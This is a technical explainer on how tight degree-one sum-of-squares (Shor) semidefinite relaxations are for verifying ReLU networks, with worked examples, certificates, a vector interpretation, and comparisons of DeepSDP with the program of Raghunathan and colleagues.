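# How tight low-degree sum-of-squares relaxations are for verifying ReLU neural networks

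## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network, and why are relaxations used?

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs tried, a proof can cover infinitely many. The condition must be expressed mathematically, which rules out many properties. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that it is very hard to define when a picture shows a dog, but easy to state that small changes to a picture must not change its label.

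Exact proofs can take exponential time, so researchers often solve an easier problem whose answer is a safe but possibly loose bound. Sums of squares of polynomials provide one family of these easier problems. The degree-one relaxation, which requires the least computation in the family, is a compromise between fast linear bounds and exact search. How loose its bound is depends on the network.

### Networks, input sets and specifications

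A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a fixed weight matrix W and bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry. In a ReLU network, that function is max(z, 0), where z is a unit's entry of Wx + b, called its pre-activation. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

Bollig gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three hidden units:

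h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₂, 0), h₃ = max(−x₂, 0), with output y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

Since h₂ − h₃ is always x₂, the output is x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), which is the larger of the two inputs.

A verification problem also needs an input set and a specification. The input set is usually a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each input, or a ball, which contains all points within some distance of a centre. A linear specification requires that a weighted sum of the outputs, c·y, not exceed a threshold t. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, formulate the task as maximising c·y over all inputs in the box, subject to the network's equations. The specification holds for every input in the box exactly when that maximum is at most t.

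Robustness fits this form. Suppose a classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score, and suppose it gives some picture the label "7". Allow each pixel to change by at most ε, so that the input set is a box around the picture. For each other label, say "1", maximise the score of "1" minus the score of "7" over the box. If the maximum is negative for every other label, no perturbation of this size changes the label. With ten labels this makes nine maximisation problems. (Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, minimise the margin of the correct label instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

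Other properties are not tied to a particular input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, built as a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Checking this again means bounding the maximum of one output over a box of inputs.

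### Undecided units and linear pieces

Verification is hard only because of the ReLUs. If each unit's pre-activation kept the same sign over the whole input set, the network would be affine there, and maximising it over a box would be trivial.

Some units' pre-activations never change sign, and interval arithmetic finds many of these units. The upper limit on a pre-activation is the bias plus the sum of each weight times whichever end of its input's range gives the larger product, and the lower limit uses the other ends. A unit whose upper limit is at most zero always outputs 0, and a unit whose lower limit is at least zero always outputs its pre-activation. A verifier can replace these decided units with linear formulas. A unit is undecided, or "unstable" in many papers, if its interval contains both negative and positive values. In deeper layers the intervals are computed from earlier intervals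 and are often wider than the true ranges, so a unit can count as undecided even though its sign never changes.

When both inputs to the example network lie between −1 and 1, the pre-activations range over [−2, 2], [−1, 1] and [−1, 1], so all three units are undecided. On the smaller box where −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0 and 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, all three units are decided and the network outputs x₂.

With k undecided units, there are 2ᵏ ways to label them active or inactive. Each labelling fixes one affine formula for the network and the region of inputs where it applies, so maximising within that region is a linear program. Solving all the programs and taking the largest answer gives the exact maximum, but thirty undecided units allow more than a billion labellings. Some labellings may not occur. In the example, the second and third units have opposite pre-activations, so only four of the eight labellings describe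 a region with any area.

The number of inputs also limits the number of pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most on the order of nᵈ pieces. Enumerating them is therefore feasible for two or three inputs, but not for the several hundred pixels of even a small image.

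### Why no efficient method can be exact on every network

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause joins three terms by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's terms, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. One ReLU therefore computes one clause, and a sum over the clauses counts how many hold.

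The proof still has to force the network's inputs, which are real numbers, to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the device Katz and colleagues used for this fails because it accepts every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, as did Katz and colleagues in a later version, so the result still holds.

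Sälzer and Lange then proved something sharper, which bears directly on relaxations of small networks. Their network has a single hidden layer and one output, its n inputs range over a box from 0 to 1, and it computes

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (sum of the three terms of a clause)),

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the clauses. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts something whenever a clause fails. So the maximum of y over the box equals n/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

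A polynomial-time method that returned the exact maximum for every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. This would prove P = NP, the widely disbelieved claim that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Linear programs of polynomial size can be solved in polynomial time. Under mild conditions, semidefinite programs of polynomial size can be too, up to a small error. Unless P = NP, any relaxation of either kind must be loose on some networks, including some with only one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to approximate the maximum within any multiplicative factor. They also show that, if 3-SAT requires exponential time, enumerating the linear pieces is essentially optimal in the worst case.

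These results concern worst-case networks, so a relaxation that is fast to compute could still be exact on a restricted class. Sälzer and Lange observe, for example, that the verification problem itself can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. A theorem that a relaxation is exact has to rely on some such assumption about the weights, the input set or the number of units.

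### Relaxation, gap and tightness

A relaxation of a maximisation problem replaces the set of allowed solutions with a larger set, usually convex, over which maximising is easier. Every original solution is still allowed, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. The relaxation gap is the difference between the two. A relaxation is tight, or exact, for a given problem if the gap is zero.

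A loose upper bound is still useful because it is never below the true maximum. On the box from −1 to 1, the example network has true maximum 1. Suppose a relaxation gives the bound 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 2.5. It does not prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, although that is true, so the verdict is "not proved". No valid bound can prove the false claim that the output never exceeds 0.5, because every valid bound is at least 1. A loose relaxation can therefore fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one, apart from rounding errors in the solver. Missed proofs still matter because a safe system without a certificate may have to fall back on costly conservative behaviour, as Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *(DNN)²*.

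### The triangle relaxation

The standard linear relaxation treats one undecided ReLU at a time. Let its pre-activation z lie in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and let h be its output. Draw z horizontally and h vertically. The true pairs (z, h) form a bent line, flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rising at 45 degrees to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and three inequalities describe it:

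- h ≥ 0, so the point lies on or above the horizontal axis;
- h ≥ z, so it lies on or above the 45-degree line;
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), so it lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

The third inequality holds because max(z, 0) is convex, and a convex function lies on or below the chord between any two points of its graph. No convex relaxation of this single unit can be smaller, since all three corners lie on the graph of max(z, 0). Ehlers proposed these inequalities in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017).

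For l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality is h ≤ (z + 2)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 1. The error is always largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l), so narrower intervals give thinner triangles.

For the example network on the box from −1 to 1, the inequalities give h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, h₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2 and h₃ ≥ 0. Together they give y ≤ (x₁ + 3)/2, which is at most 2. The relaxation attains this value at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, with hidden values 1.5, 0.5 and 0. At the same input, the real network has hidden values 1, 0 and 0 and outputs 1. The true maximum over the box is also 1, so the bound is too high by 1, even though the relaxation of each ReLU is the best possible.

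The loss comes from relaxing the units separately, which ignores how their outputs vary together. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and showed that a large class of linear verifiers cannot overcome it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding the tightest convex relaxation of the whole network is no easier than solving the original problem.

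### What exact methods do with the bounds

Exact methods combine such bounds with a search. A mixed-integer program gives each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and adds h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) to the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the allowed pairs (z, h) form exactly the same triangle as before. Branch and bound starts from a relaxation and splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, for instance into inputs that make a unit active and inputs that make it inactive.

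To prove that the example output never exceeds 1.5, we can split on the sign of x₂, which fixes whether two of the units are active. With recomputed intervals, the triangle bound for x₂ ≤ 0 is 4/3, which is low enough to settle that half. For x₂ ≥ 0 the bound is 5/3, which is still too large. Splitting that half again on the sign of x₁ − x₂ leaves two linear pieces with maximum 1, which completes the proof.

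The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, postpones splits until they are necessary, but Salman and colleagues report that it can still take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. A tighter relaxation ends more branches early but takes more computation on each branch.

### Semidefinite programs

Semidefinite programs are one way to relate the units to each other. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, s) is positive semidefinite exactly when s ≥ t². If s = 1, the matrix is positive semidefinite at t = 1, where its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, but not at t = 2, where they are 3 and −1.

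A semidefinite program maximises a linear function of the entries of such a matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the condition that the matrix is positive semidefinite. For example, we can maximise t subject to s ≤ 4. The matrix condition gives t² ≤ s, so t² ≤ 4 and the maximum is t = 2.

A linear program can only approximate the condition s ≥ t². Each vector v = (a, −1) gives one linear inequality, s ≥ 2at − a², whose boundary is the tangent to the parabola s = t² at t = a. Finitely many of these inequalities still allow some points below the parabola, while the matrix condition imposes the inequalities for every a at once. Zhang and colleagues say the advantage of semidefinite relaxations for verification is that one matrix condition enforces quadratic relations that would otherwise take infinitely many linear constraints.

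Quadratic relations matter here because they can describe a ReLU exactly. h = max(z, 0) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, since the product is zero only if h = 0 or h = z. The only nonlinear terms are h² and hz, and a semidefinite program can give each product of two variables its own entry in the matrix.

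## What is the degree-one sum-of-squares relaxation?

Imposing the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 on every ReLU turns verification into a quadratically constrained quadratic program, in which the objective and all the constraints are polynomials of degree at most two. This rewriting is exact, so the problem is as hard as before. The degree-one relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and links the new variables to the old ones through a matrix condition. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced this relaxation for ReLU networks.

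### The quadratic program

Take a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs xⱼ range over intervals [lⱼ, uⱼ], and hidden unit i has pre-activation zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and output hᵢ. The task is to

maximise c·h, subject to

- hᵢ ≥ 0, hᵢ ≥ zᵢ and hᵢ(hᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 for every hidden unit i,
- (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 for every input j.

Here zᵢ is shorthand for wᵢ·x + bᵢ, so the only variables are the inputs and the hidden outputs. The product (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) is nonnegative exactly when xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. Two linear inequalities would describe the same box and leave the exact problem unchanged, but they would give a very different relaxation.

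The equations hᵢ(hᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 are the only source of non-convexity. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) uses hᵢ(hᵢ − zᵢ) ≤ 0 instead, which describes the same function because hᵢ ≥ 0 and hᵢ ≥ zᵢ already make the product nonnegative. For deeper networks, the outputs of one layer replace the inputs in the next layer's constraints, and the program keeps its form.

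### Lifting the products into a matrix

Consider a single unit whose pre-activation z is itself the input. Put the constant 1 and the two variables in a vector v = (1, z, h). The matrix vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, and its rows are

- (1, z, h),
- (z, z², zh),
- (h, zh, h²).

We write Z for z², Y for zh and H for h². The ReLU equation h² = zh becomes H = Y, and the box constraint becomes Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu. Both are linear in the entries of the matrix, as are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

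The new variables must still equal the products they replace. A symmetric matrix with 1 in its top left corner has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Only the rank condition makes the problem hard. Dropping it and keeping positive semidefiniteness gives a semidefinite program. Every solution allowed in the original problem still gives an allowed matrix, so the optimum of this program is an upper bound on the original optimum. This construction works for any quadratic program and is called Shor's relaxation. With only the ReLU constraints and quadratic input constraints, it is the plain degree-one relaxation.

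For z in [−1, 1], one matrix that the relaxation allows has rows (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (½, ½, ½). Its top row gives z = 0 and h = ½, although a ReLU outputs 0 when its input is 0. The matrix is the average of the true matrices for z = 1, h = 1 and for z = −1, h = 0. Its entries are therefore the means of z, h, z², zh and h² over two equally likely solutions. Statisticians call such means moments, hence the name "moment matrix".

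Any convex relaxation must allow averages of true solutions, but these don't loosen the bound, because a linear objective is never larger at an average than at the best of the solutions averaged. The bound can be loose only if the relaxation also allows a matrix that is not an average of true ones. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens. Any positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, but the relaxation imposes H = Y only on the sum. Some terms can therefore break the ReLU equation in one direction and others in the opposite direction, so that their errors cancel.

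For a full network, the matrix has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each hidden unit. The matrix for the example network that computes the larger of two inputs has six rows and 21 distinct entries, one of which is fixed at 1. The deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 350 hidden units, so its matrix has 1,135 rows.

### Certificates

Every semidefinite program has a dual, a second program whose solutions bound the value of the first. Here, solving the dual amounts to searching for an algebraic proof that the objective never exceeds some number t. The proof is an identity, called a sum-of-squares certificate, that expresses t minus the objective as a sum of terms that are nonnegative at every point that satisfies the constraints. Each term is the square of a polynomial, a nonnegative multiple of an expression that the constraints require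 to be nonnegative, or any multiple, positive or negative, of an expression that they require to be zero. In the degree-one relaxation, the squared polynomials have degree at most one and the multipliers are constants.

Let z range over [−1, 1] and let the objective be h. The true maximum is 1, at z = 1. The certificate is

1 − h = ½(1 + z − 2h)² + ½(1 − z²) − 2h(h − z) + (h − z).

To check it, expand the square:

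½(1 + z − 2h)² = ½ + ½z² + 2h² + z − 2h − 2zh.

Adding ½(1 − z²) removes the z² term and brings the constant to 1. Subtracting 2h(h − z) removes the h² and zh terms, which leaves 1 + z − 2h. Adding h − z then gives 1 − h. The square and h − z are nonnegative, 1 − z² is nonnegative on the interval, and h(h − z) is zero for a ReLU, so 1 − h ≥ 0 for every input in the interval. Anyone can check this without trusting the solver that found the identity.

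At the maximiser, z = 1 and h = 1, the left side of the certificate is zero, so every term on the right must be zero there too. The certificate therefore cannot use the constraint h ≥ 0, since h is 1 at that point, and the squared polynomial must have a root at (1, 1). Matching the remaining coefficients then determines all the multipliers.

A computer matches the coefficients by semidefinite programming. Any sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most one has the form vᵀSv for some positive semidefinite matrix S. In the example, S is ½aaᵀ with a = (1, 1, −2). The unknowns are S, the multipliers and t. The coefficient equations are linear in all of them, and the program minimises t.

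If a certificate proves the bound t, then every matrix M that the relaxation allows has objective value at most t. To show this, we replace each product in the certificate by the corresponding entry of M. The identity still holds because the coefficients of each product match on both sides. A square (a·v)² becomes aᵀMa, which is nonnegative because M is positive semidefinite, and the other terms keep their signs because M satisfies the lifted constraints. In the example, the matrix whose entries are all 1 has objective value 1 and the certificate proves t = 1, so the matrix and the certificate are both optimal and the relaxation is tight.

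Zhang constrains h(h − z) with an inequality where Raghunathan and colleagues use an equation, but in the plain relaxation the two versions give the same bound. An equation allows its multiplier to have either sign, while an inequality allows only one. Here h² appears in no other constraint, so the multiplier on h(h − z) has to cancel the h² term that comes from the squares. The coefficient of that term is never negative, so the multiplier always has the sign that the inequality allows. This argument no longer applies once activation bounds are added in quadratic form, because h² then appears elsewhere.

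The best certificate matches the optimum of the relaxation if both programs are strictly feasible, which requires solutions whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues. This condition can fail for deep networks. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) computed the largest margin of strict feasibility for trained networks with 20 units per layer, using the relaxation with activation bounds. They posed 50 problems on each of two image datasets. The margin shrank steadily with depth and was zero, up to numerical error, from ten layers on. At 16 layers, their solver finished none of the problems, even though it used 512-bit arithmetic. Any certificate the solver returns is still a proof once its identity is checked, but the solver may fail to find a good one.

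### How to write the input box

The certificate above used ½(1 − z²), which comes from describing the interval by the quadratic inequality 1 − z² ≥ 0. If we describe the same interval only by the linear inequalities 1 + z ≥ 0 and 1 − z ≥ 0, the degree-one relaxation gives no finite upper bound on h.

In a certificate for t − h, a square that involves z would contribute a positive multiple of z², which no remaining constraint can cancel, so no square can involve z. Nothing can then cancel the zh term in h(h − z), so the multiplier of that equation must be zero. Then nothing can cancel h² either, so the squares cannot involve h and must be constants. Only the linear constraints remain, and h never has a negative coefficient in them, so no combination of them can produce the term −h.

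The same failure appears on the matrix side. For any positive number k, the matrix with rows (1, 0, k), (0, 4k², 2k²) and (k, 2k², 2k²) is positive semidefinite and satisfies H = Y, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Here z = 0 lies inside the interval, but h = k can be arbitrarily large. The quadratic constraint requires Z ≤ 1, which excludes this matrix for large k, while the linear inequalities place no limit on Z. The same failure occurs in any network with one hidden layer whose objective gives positive weight to a unit that depends on the inputs.

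The quadratic inequality makes the linear inequalities l ≤ z ≤ u redundant. Positive semidefiniteness gives z² ≤ Z, so Z ≤ (l + u)z − lu implies (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0, which holds only when z is between l and u.

In the degree-two relaxation the difference disappears, because certificates there may have total degree four and may multiply a constraint by a square. The identity

1 − z² = ½(1 + z)²(1 − z) + ½(1 − z)²(1 + z)

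builds the quadratic constraint from the linear ones, and its terms have degree three. Azuma and colleagues write the box as linear inequalities and prove their tightness theorem at order 2, which is the degree-two relaxation. With that encoding, order 1 could not have worked. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether order 1 with a quadratic box would be tight on the same networks.

One can also multiply constraints on different inputs. A box in n dimensions yields 2n² − n products of pairs of its linear constraints, but the n products used above already describe it exactly. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, found in their computations that the remaining products did not tighten the relaxation. A single quadratic inequality describes a ball or an ellipsoid, while for a general polytope they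 multiply pairs of its linear inequalities.

### The vector picture

Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products of some list of vectors, so we can treat the entries of the moment matrix as inner products. Let the constant 1 correspond to a vector **e**, each input to a vector **x**ⱼ and each hidden output to a vector **h**ᵢ. The weights and bias give each pre-activation a vector **z**ᵢ, with the bias multiplying **e**. The top left entry of the matrix is 1, so **e** has length one. The relaxation assigns each variable the inner product of its vector with **e**, which is the signed length of the vector's projection onto **e**.

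The input constraint is |**x**ⱼ|² ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)(**e**·**x**ⱼ) − lⱼuⱼ. Completing the square shows that **x**ⱼ lies in the ball whose diameter runs from lⱼ**e** to uⱼ**e**. A true input must lie on this diameter, but the relaxation also allows points off it.

The ReLU equation becomes **h**·(**h** − **z**) = 0, so **h** and **h** − **z** are perpendicular. By Thales' theorem, **h** lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **z**. With Zhang's inequality, **h** may lie anywhere in the ball that this sphere encloses. The conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z require the projection of **h** onto **e** to be nonnegative and at least as large as **z**'s, which leaves only a cap of the ball.

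The ball has centre **z**/2 and radius |**z**|/2, so the largest output the relaxation allows is

½(**e**·**z** + |**z**|).

An ordinary ReLU satisfies max(z, 0) = ½(z + |z|), so the relaxation amounts to replacing |z| with the length of a vector **z** whose projection onto **e** is z. If **z** is parallel to **e**, the two are equal and the unit's output is correct. If **z** has a component perpendicular to **e**, its length exceeds |z| and the output can be too large by half the difference. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded from this that any added constraint that keeps the squared length of **z** small, for a given projection, tightens the bound.

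The lengths also show how the relaxation makes the units depend on each other. Raghunathan and colleagues considered two inputs between −ε and ε and the objective max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Take ε = 1. The true maximum is 2. The triangle relaxation, which treats the units separately, allows 3. The degree-one relaxation allows at most

½(2**e**·**x**₁ + |**x**₁ + **x**₂| + |**x**₁ − **x**₂|).

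The vectors **x**₁ and **x**₂ have length at most 1. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of their sum and difference add up to at most 4. The lengths of the sum and difference therefore add up to at most 2√2, so they cannot both be 2. This gives the bound 1 + √2, about 2.41. The relaxation attains this bound when **x**₁ = **e** and **x**₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to **e**.

On the example network from the previous section, max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of ½ + 3√3/4, about 1.80. The triangle bound was 2, and the true maximum is 1. In a plane with **e** = (1, 0), the optimal input vectors are **x**₁ = (√3/2, ½) and **x**₂ = (0, −1), and the hidden vectors are (3√3/4, ¾), (½, −½) and (0, 0). The bound is the sum of the first coordinates of the first two hidden vectors, minus that of the third.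 It is tight enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.9, which the triangle bound is not, but too loose to prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 1.5.

If every vector in a solution is a multiple of **e**, the inner products are ordinary products of numbers, so the matrix has rank one and the solution is feasible for the original problem. The gap is zero exactly when some optimal solution of the relaxation has all its vectors collinear with **e**. If such a solution exists, its value cannot exceed the true maximum, so the gap is zero. Conversely, if the gap is zero, an input that attains the true maximum gives a collinear solution that is optimal for the relaxation. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita prove this criterion as a lemma in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025).

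Zhang uses a stricter definition, under which a relaxation is tight only if the collinear solution is the unique optimum. His reason is computational. When there are several optima, interior-point solvers converge to one with the highest rank, and it is usually impossible to recover the worst input from a high-rank matrix.

A relaxation that is tight by Zhang's definition always has zero gap, but a relaxation can have zero gap without being tight by his definition. An example is the function |z| on [−1, 1], built as max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0). The relaxation bounds its output by ½(**e**·**z** + |**z**|) + ½(−**e**·**z** + |**z**|) = |**z**| ≤ 1, which is the true maximum, so the gap is zero. But every unit vector **z** attains the bound, including vectors perpendicular to **e**, so the relaxation is not tight in Zhang's sense.

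### Two programs built on this relaxation

Brown and colleagues divide semidefinite verifiers into primal ones, which work with the moment matrix, and dual ones. The program of Raghunathan and colleagues is primal. It maximises the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one over the moment matrix, with the ReLU constraints written as equations and the input box in quadratic form. For networks with several layers, Raghunathan and colleagues also compute activation bounds by interval arithmetic and impose them on the hidden units in the same quadratic form. The program has a finite optimum without these bounds, but with them it is no longer the plain degree-one relaxation.

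DeepSDP, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, starts from the certificate. It uses a technique from control theory called the S-procedure, which proves a quadratic inequality by adding up other quadratic inequalities with suitable weights. The ingredients are three matrices:

- P combines the constraints on the inputs with nonnegative weights, so its quadratic form is nonnegative on the whole input set;
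- Q combines the constraints on the ReLUs, so its quadratic form is nonnegative whenever the outputs are correct;
- S encodes the property to prove, and its quadratic form is at most zero exactly when c·y ≤ d for the network's output y.

Substituting the weights and biases makes all three quadratic forms act on the same vector (x, h, 1). The solver looks for a P and a Q such that the sum of the three matrices has no positive eigenvalue. If it finds them, the sum of the three quadratic forms is at most zero for every input. The parts from P and Q are nonnegative, so the part from S must be at most zero, which proves the property. Making d a variable and minimising it gives the best bound of this kind. The negative of the sum of the three matrices is, up to a constant factor, the matrix S of the previous certificates, which held the squares. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness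 of Neural Networks* likewise presents DeepSDP as a dual and writes out the corresponding quadratic program.

With identical constraints and strict feasibility, the two programs would return the same number. In practice they differ because their constraints do. DeepSDP can include an inequality for every pair of units, which says that the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1:

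(hⱼ − hᵢ)(hⱼ − hᵢ − zⱼ + zᵢ) ≤ 0.

The two units in a pair may come from different layers. Fazlyab and colleagues saw a considerable benefit from pairing units across layers but none from pairing units within a layer. They also use activation bounds differently. When interval arithmetic shows that a unit is always active or always inactive, they replace some of its inequalities with equations, whose multipliers may take either sign.

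Their comparison on random networks with ten inputs shows roughly how large the effect is. With one hidden layer, the average upper bound over 100 networks was 1.12 for DeepSDP, 1.13 for the program of Raghunathan and colleagues, and 1.81 for the linear relaxation, against a true average maximum of 1.07. With five hidden layers, the three averages were 218.8, 266.3 and 3,004.9, and no exact value was available. So with a single layer the pairwise constraints hardly matter, and most of the improvement over linear bounds comes from the lift that the two semidefinite programs share.

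DeepSDP also applies to activation functions other than ReLU, because it needs only quadratic inequalities that the function satisfies. Smooth functions such as tanh satisfy several. These inequalities only restrict the function's output for a given input, whereas the three ReLU conditions determine it exactly before the lift.

### Names for the same relaxation

Researchers number these relaxations in several ways, so the same number can refer to different programs. In one convention, the degree is that of the polynomials squared in the certificate. Azuma and colleagues define the order of a relaxation as half the maximum total degree of the certificate, so order 1 and degree one coincide. "Level" usually means the order, as a position in the Lasserre hierarchy of relaxations.

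"Degree 2" is the most confusing label. Many theoretical computer scientists count the total degree of the certificate, so their degree 2 is the semidefinite relaxation that takes the least computation. In one place, Azuma and colleagues use "degree 2" for certificates of order 2, whose total degree can be as high as 4.

Brown and colleagues call a relaxation second-order if its variables stand for products of two neuron values, so the order-1 relaxation is second-order in their terms. Their "0-SOS" is the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which also requires every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative. The zero marks the start of a separate hierarchy that approximates a smaller set of matrices.

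| Name | What the number counts | Relaxation it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | Degree of the squared polynomials | Degree-one |
| Order 1, level 1 | Half the total degree of the certificate | Degree-one |
| Shor's relaxation | (no number) | Degree-one |
| Degree 2, by total degree | Total degree of the certificate | Degree-one |
| Degree 2, as Azuma and colleagues use it once | Order | Degree-two |
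| Order 2, level 2 | Half the total degree of the certificate | Degree-two |
| Second-order, in Brown and colleagues | Degree of the products that have variables | Degree-one and its variants |
| 0-SOS | Position in a hierarchy for completely positive matrices | Doubly nonnegative |

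## When is the degree-one relaxation exact for a single ReLU?

Even a single ReLU can have a relaxation gap. Let its pre-activation z range over [m − R, m + R], where m is the centre of the interval and R is half its width, and maximise its output h. The true maximum is max(0, m + R). The plain degree-one relaxation gives

- m + R if m ≥ 0 or R ≥ 2|m|,
- R²/(4|m|) if m < 0 and R < 2|m|.

We derived this formula ourselves, so we show every step. The first case is u ≥ −l/3, where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the interval. The relaxation therefore gives the true maximum of an undecided unit if the interval extends at least a third as far above zero as below it. Otherwise, its bound is too high.

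### Maximising over the ball

In the vector picture, the quadratic interval constraint puts **z** in the ball with centre m**e** and radius R. The largest output the relaxation allows for a given **z** is ½(**e**·**z** + |**z**|), so we maximise this expression over the ball.

The number of inputs makes no difference. Suppose z = w·x + b and each input xⱼ ranges over an interval of half-width ρⱼ. Each vector **x**ⱼ can then lie up to ρⱼ from the centre of its ball, so the vector **z** can lie up to Σ|wⱼ|ρⱼ from m**e**, in any direction. This sum is half the width of z's true range, so it equals R.

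Write p for **e**·**z**, which is the value the relaxation assigns to z, and r for |**z**|. Then p lies between −r and r, and expanding |**z** − m**e**|² ≤ R² gives

r² − 2mp + m² ≤ R².

Suppose first that m ≥ 0. No vector in the ball is longer than m + R, so p, r and their average ½(p + r) are all at most m + R. The vector (m + R)**e** attains this bound.

Now suppose that m < 0, and write a for |m|. The constraint becomes p ≤ (R² − a² − r²)/(2a), and substituting this into the objective gives

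½(p + r) ≤ [R² − (r − a)²]/(4a).

The right side is largest at r = a, where it equals R²/(4a). To attain this value we need p = (R² − 2a²)/(2a), which is never below −a but exceeds r = a when R > 2a. So if R ≤ 2a, the maximum is R²/(4a).

If R > 2a, the condition p ≤ r becomes the limiting one. When r ≤ R − a, the objective is at most r, and so at most R − a. When r > R − a, r is also greater than a, so the right side of the inequality falls as r grows and is smaller than its value at r = R − a, which is R − a. The maximum is therefore R − a, or m + R, and the vector (R − a)**e** attains it.

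The relaxation is always exact for the smallest output. It requires h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and z is at least m − R, so its lower bound is max(0, m − R), which is the true minimum.

### A positive bound on an inactive unit

Let z range over [−2, 0], so that m = −1 and R = 1. The ReLU outputs 0 for every z in this interval, but the formula gives ¼. The relaxation attains ¼ at the moment matrix with rows

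- (1, −½, ¼),
- (−½, 1, ¼),
- (¼, ¼, ¼).

Here z = −½ and h = ¼, so h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The entries for h² and zh are both ¼, so the ReLU equation holds. Both sides of the interval constraint Z ≤ −2z equal 1, so it holds too.

The matrix is positive semidefinite because it equals ¼vvᵀ + ¾wwᵀ, where v = (1, 1, 1) and w = (1, −1, 0). These vectors represent z = 1, h = 1 and z = −1, h = 0, which are both correct input-output pairs of a ReLU. But z = 1 lies outside the interval. The relaxation allows it because it enforces the interval constraint, z² + 2z ≤ 0, only on average. The left side equals 3 at z = 1 and −1 at z = −1, so its weighted average is 0.

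No allowed matrix has a larger h, because

¼ − h = (½ + z/2 − h)² + ¼(−z² − 2z) − h(h − z).

The square expands to ¼ + z²/4 + h² + z/2 − h − zh. Adding ¼(−z² − 2z) removes the z² and z terms, and subtracting h(h − z) removes the h² and zh terms, which leaves ¼ − h. The matrix and the certificate together prove that the relaxation's value is ¼.

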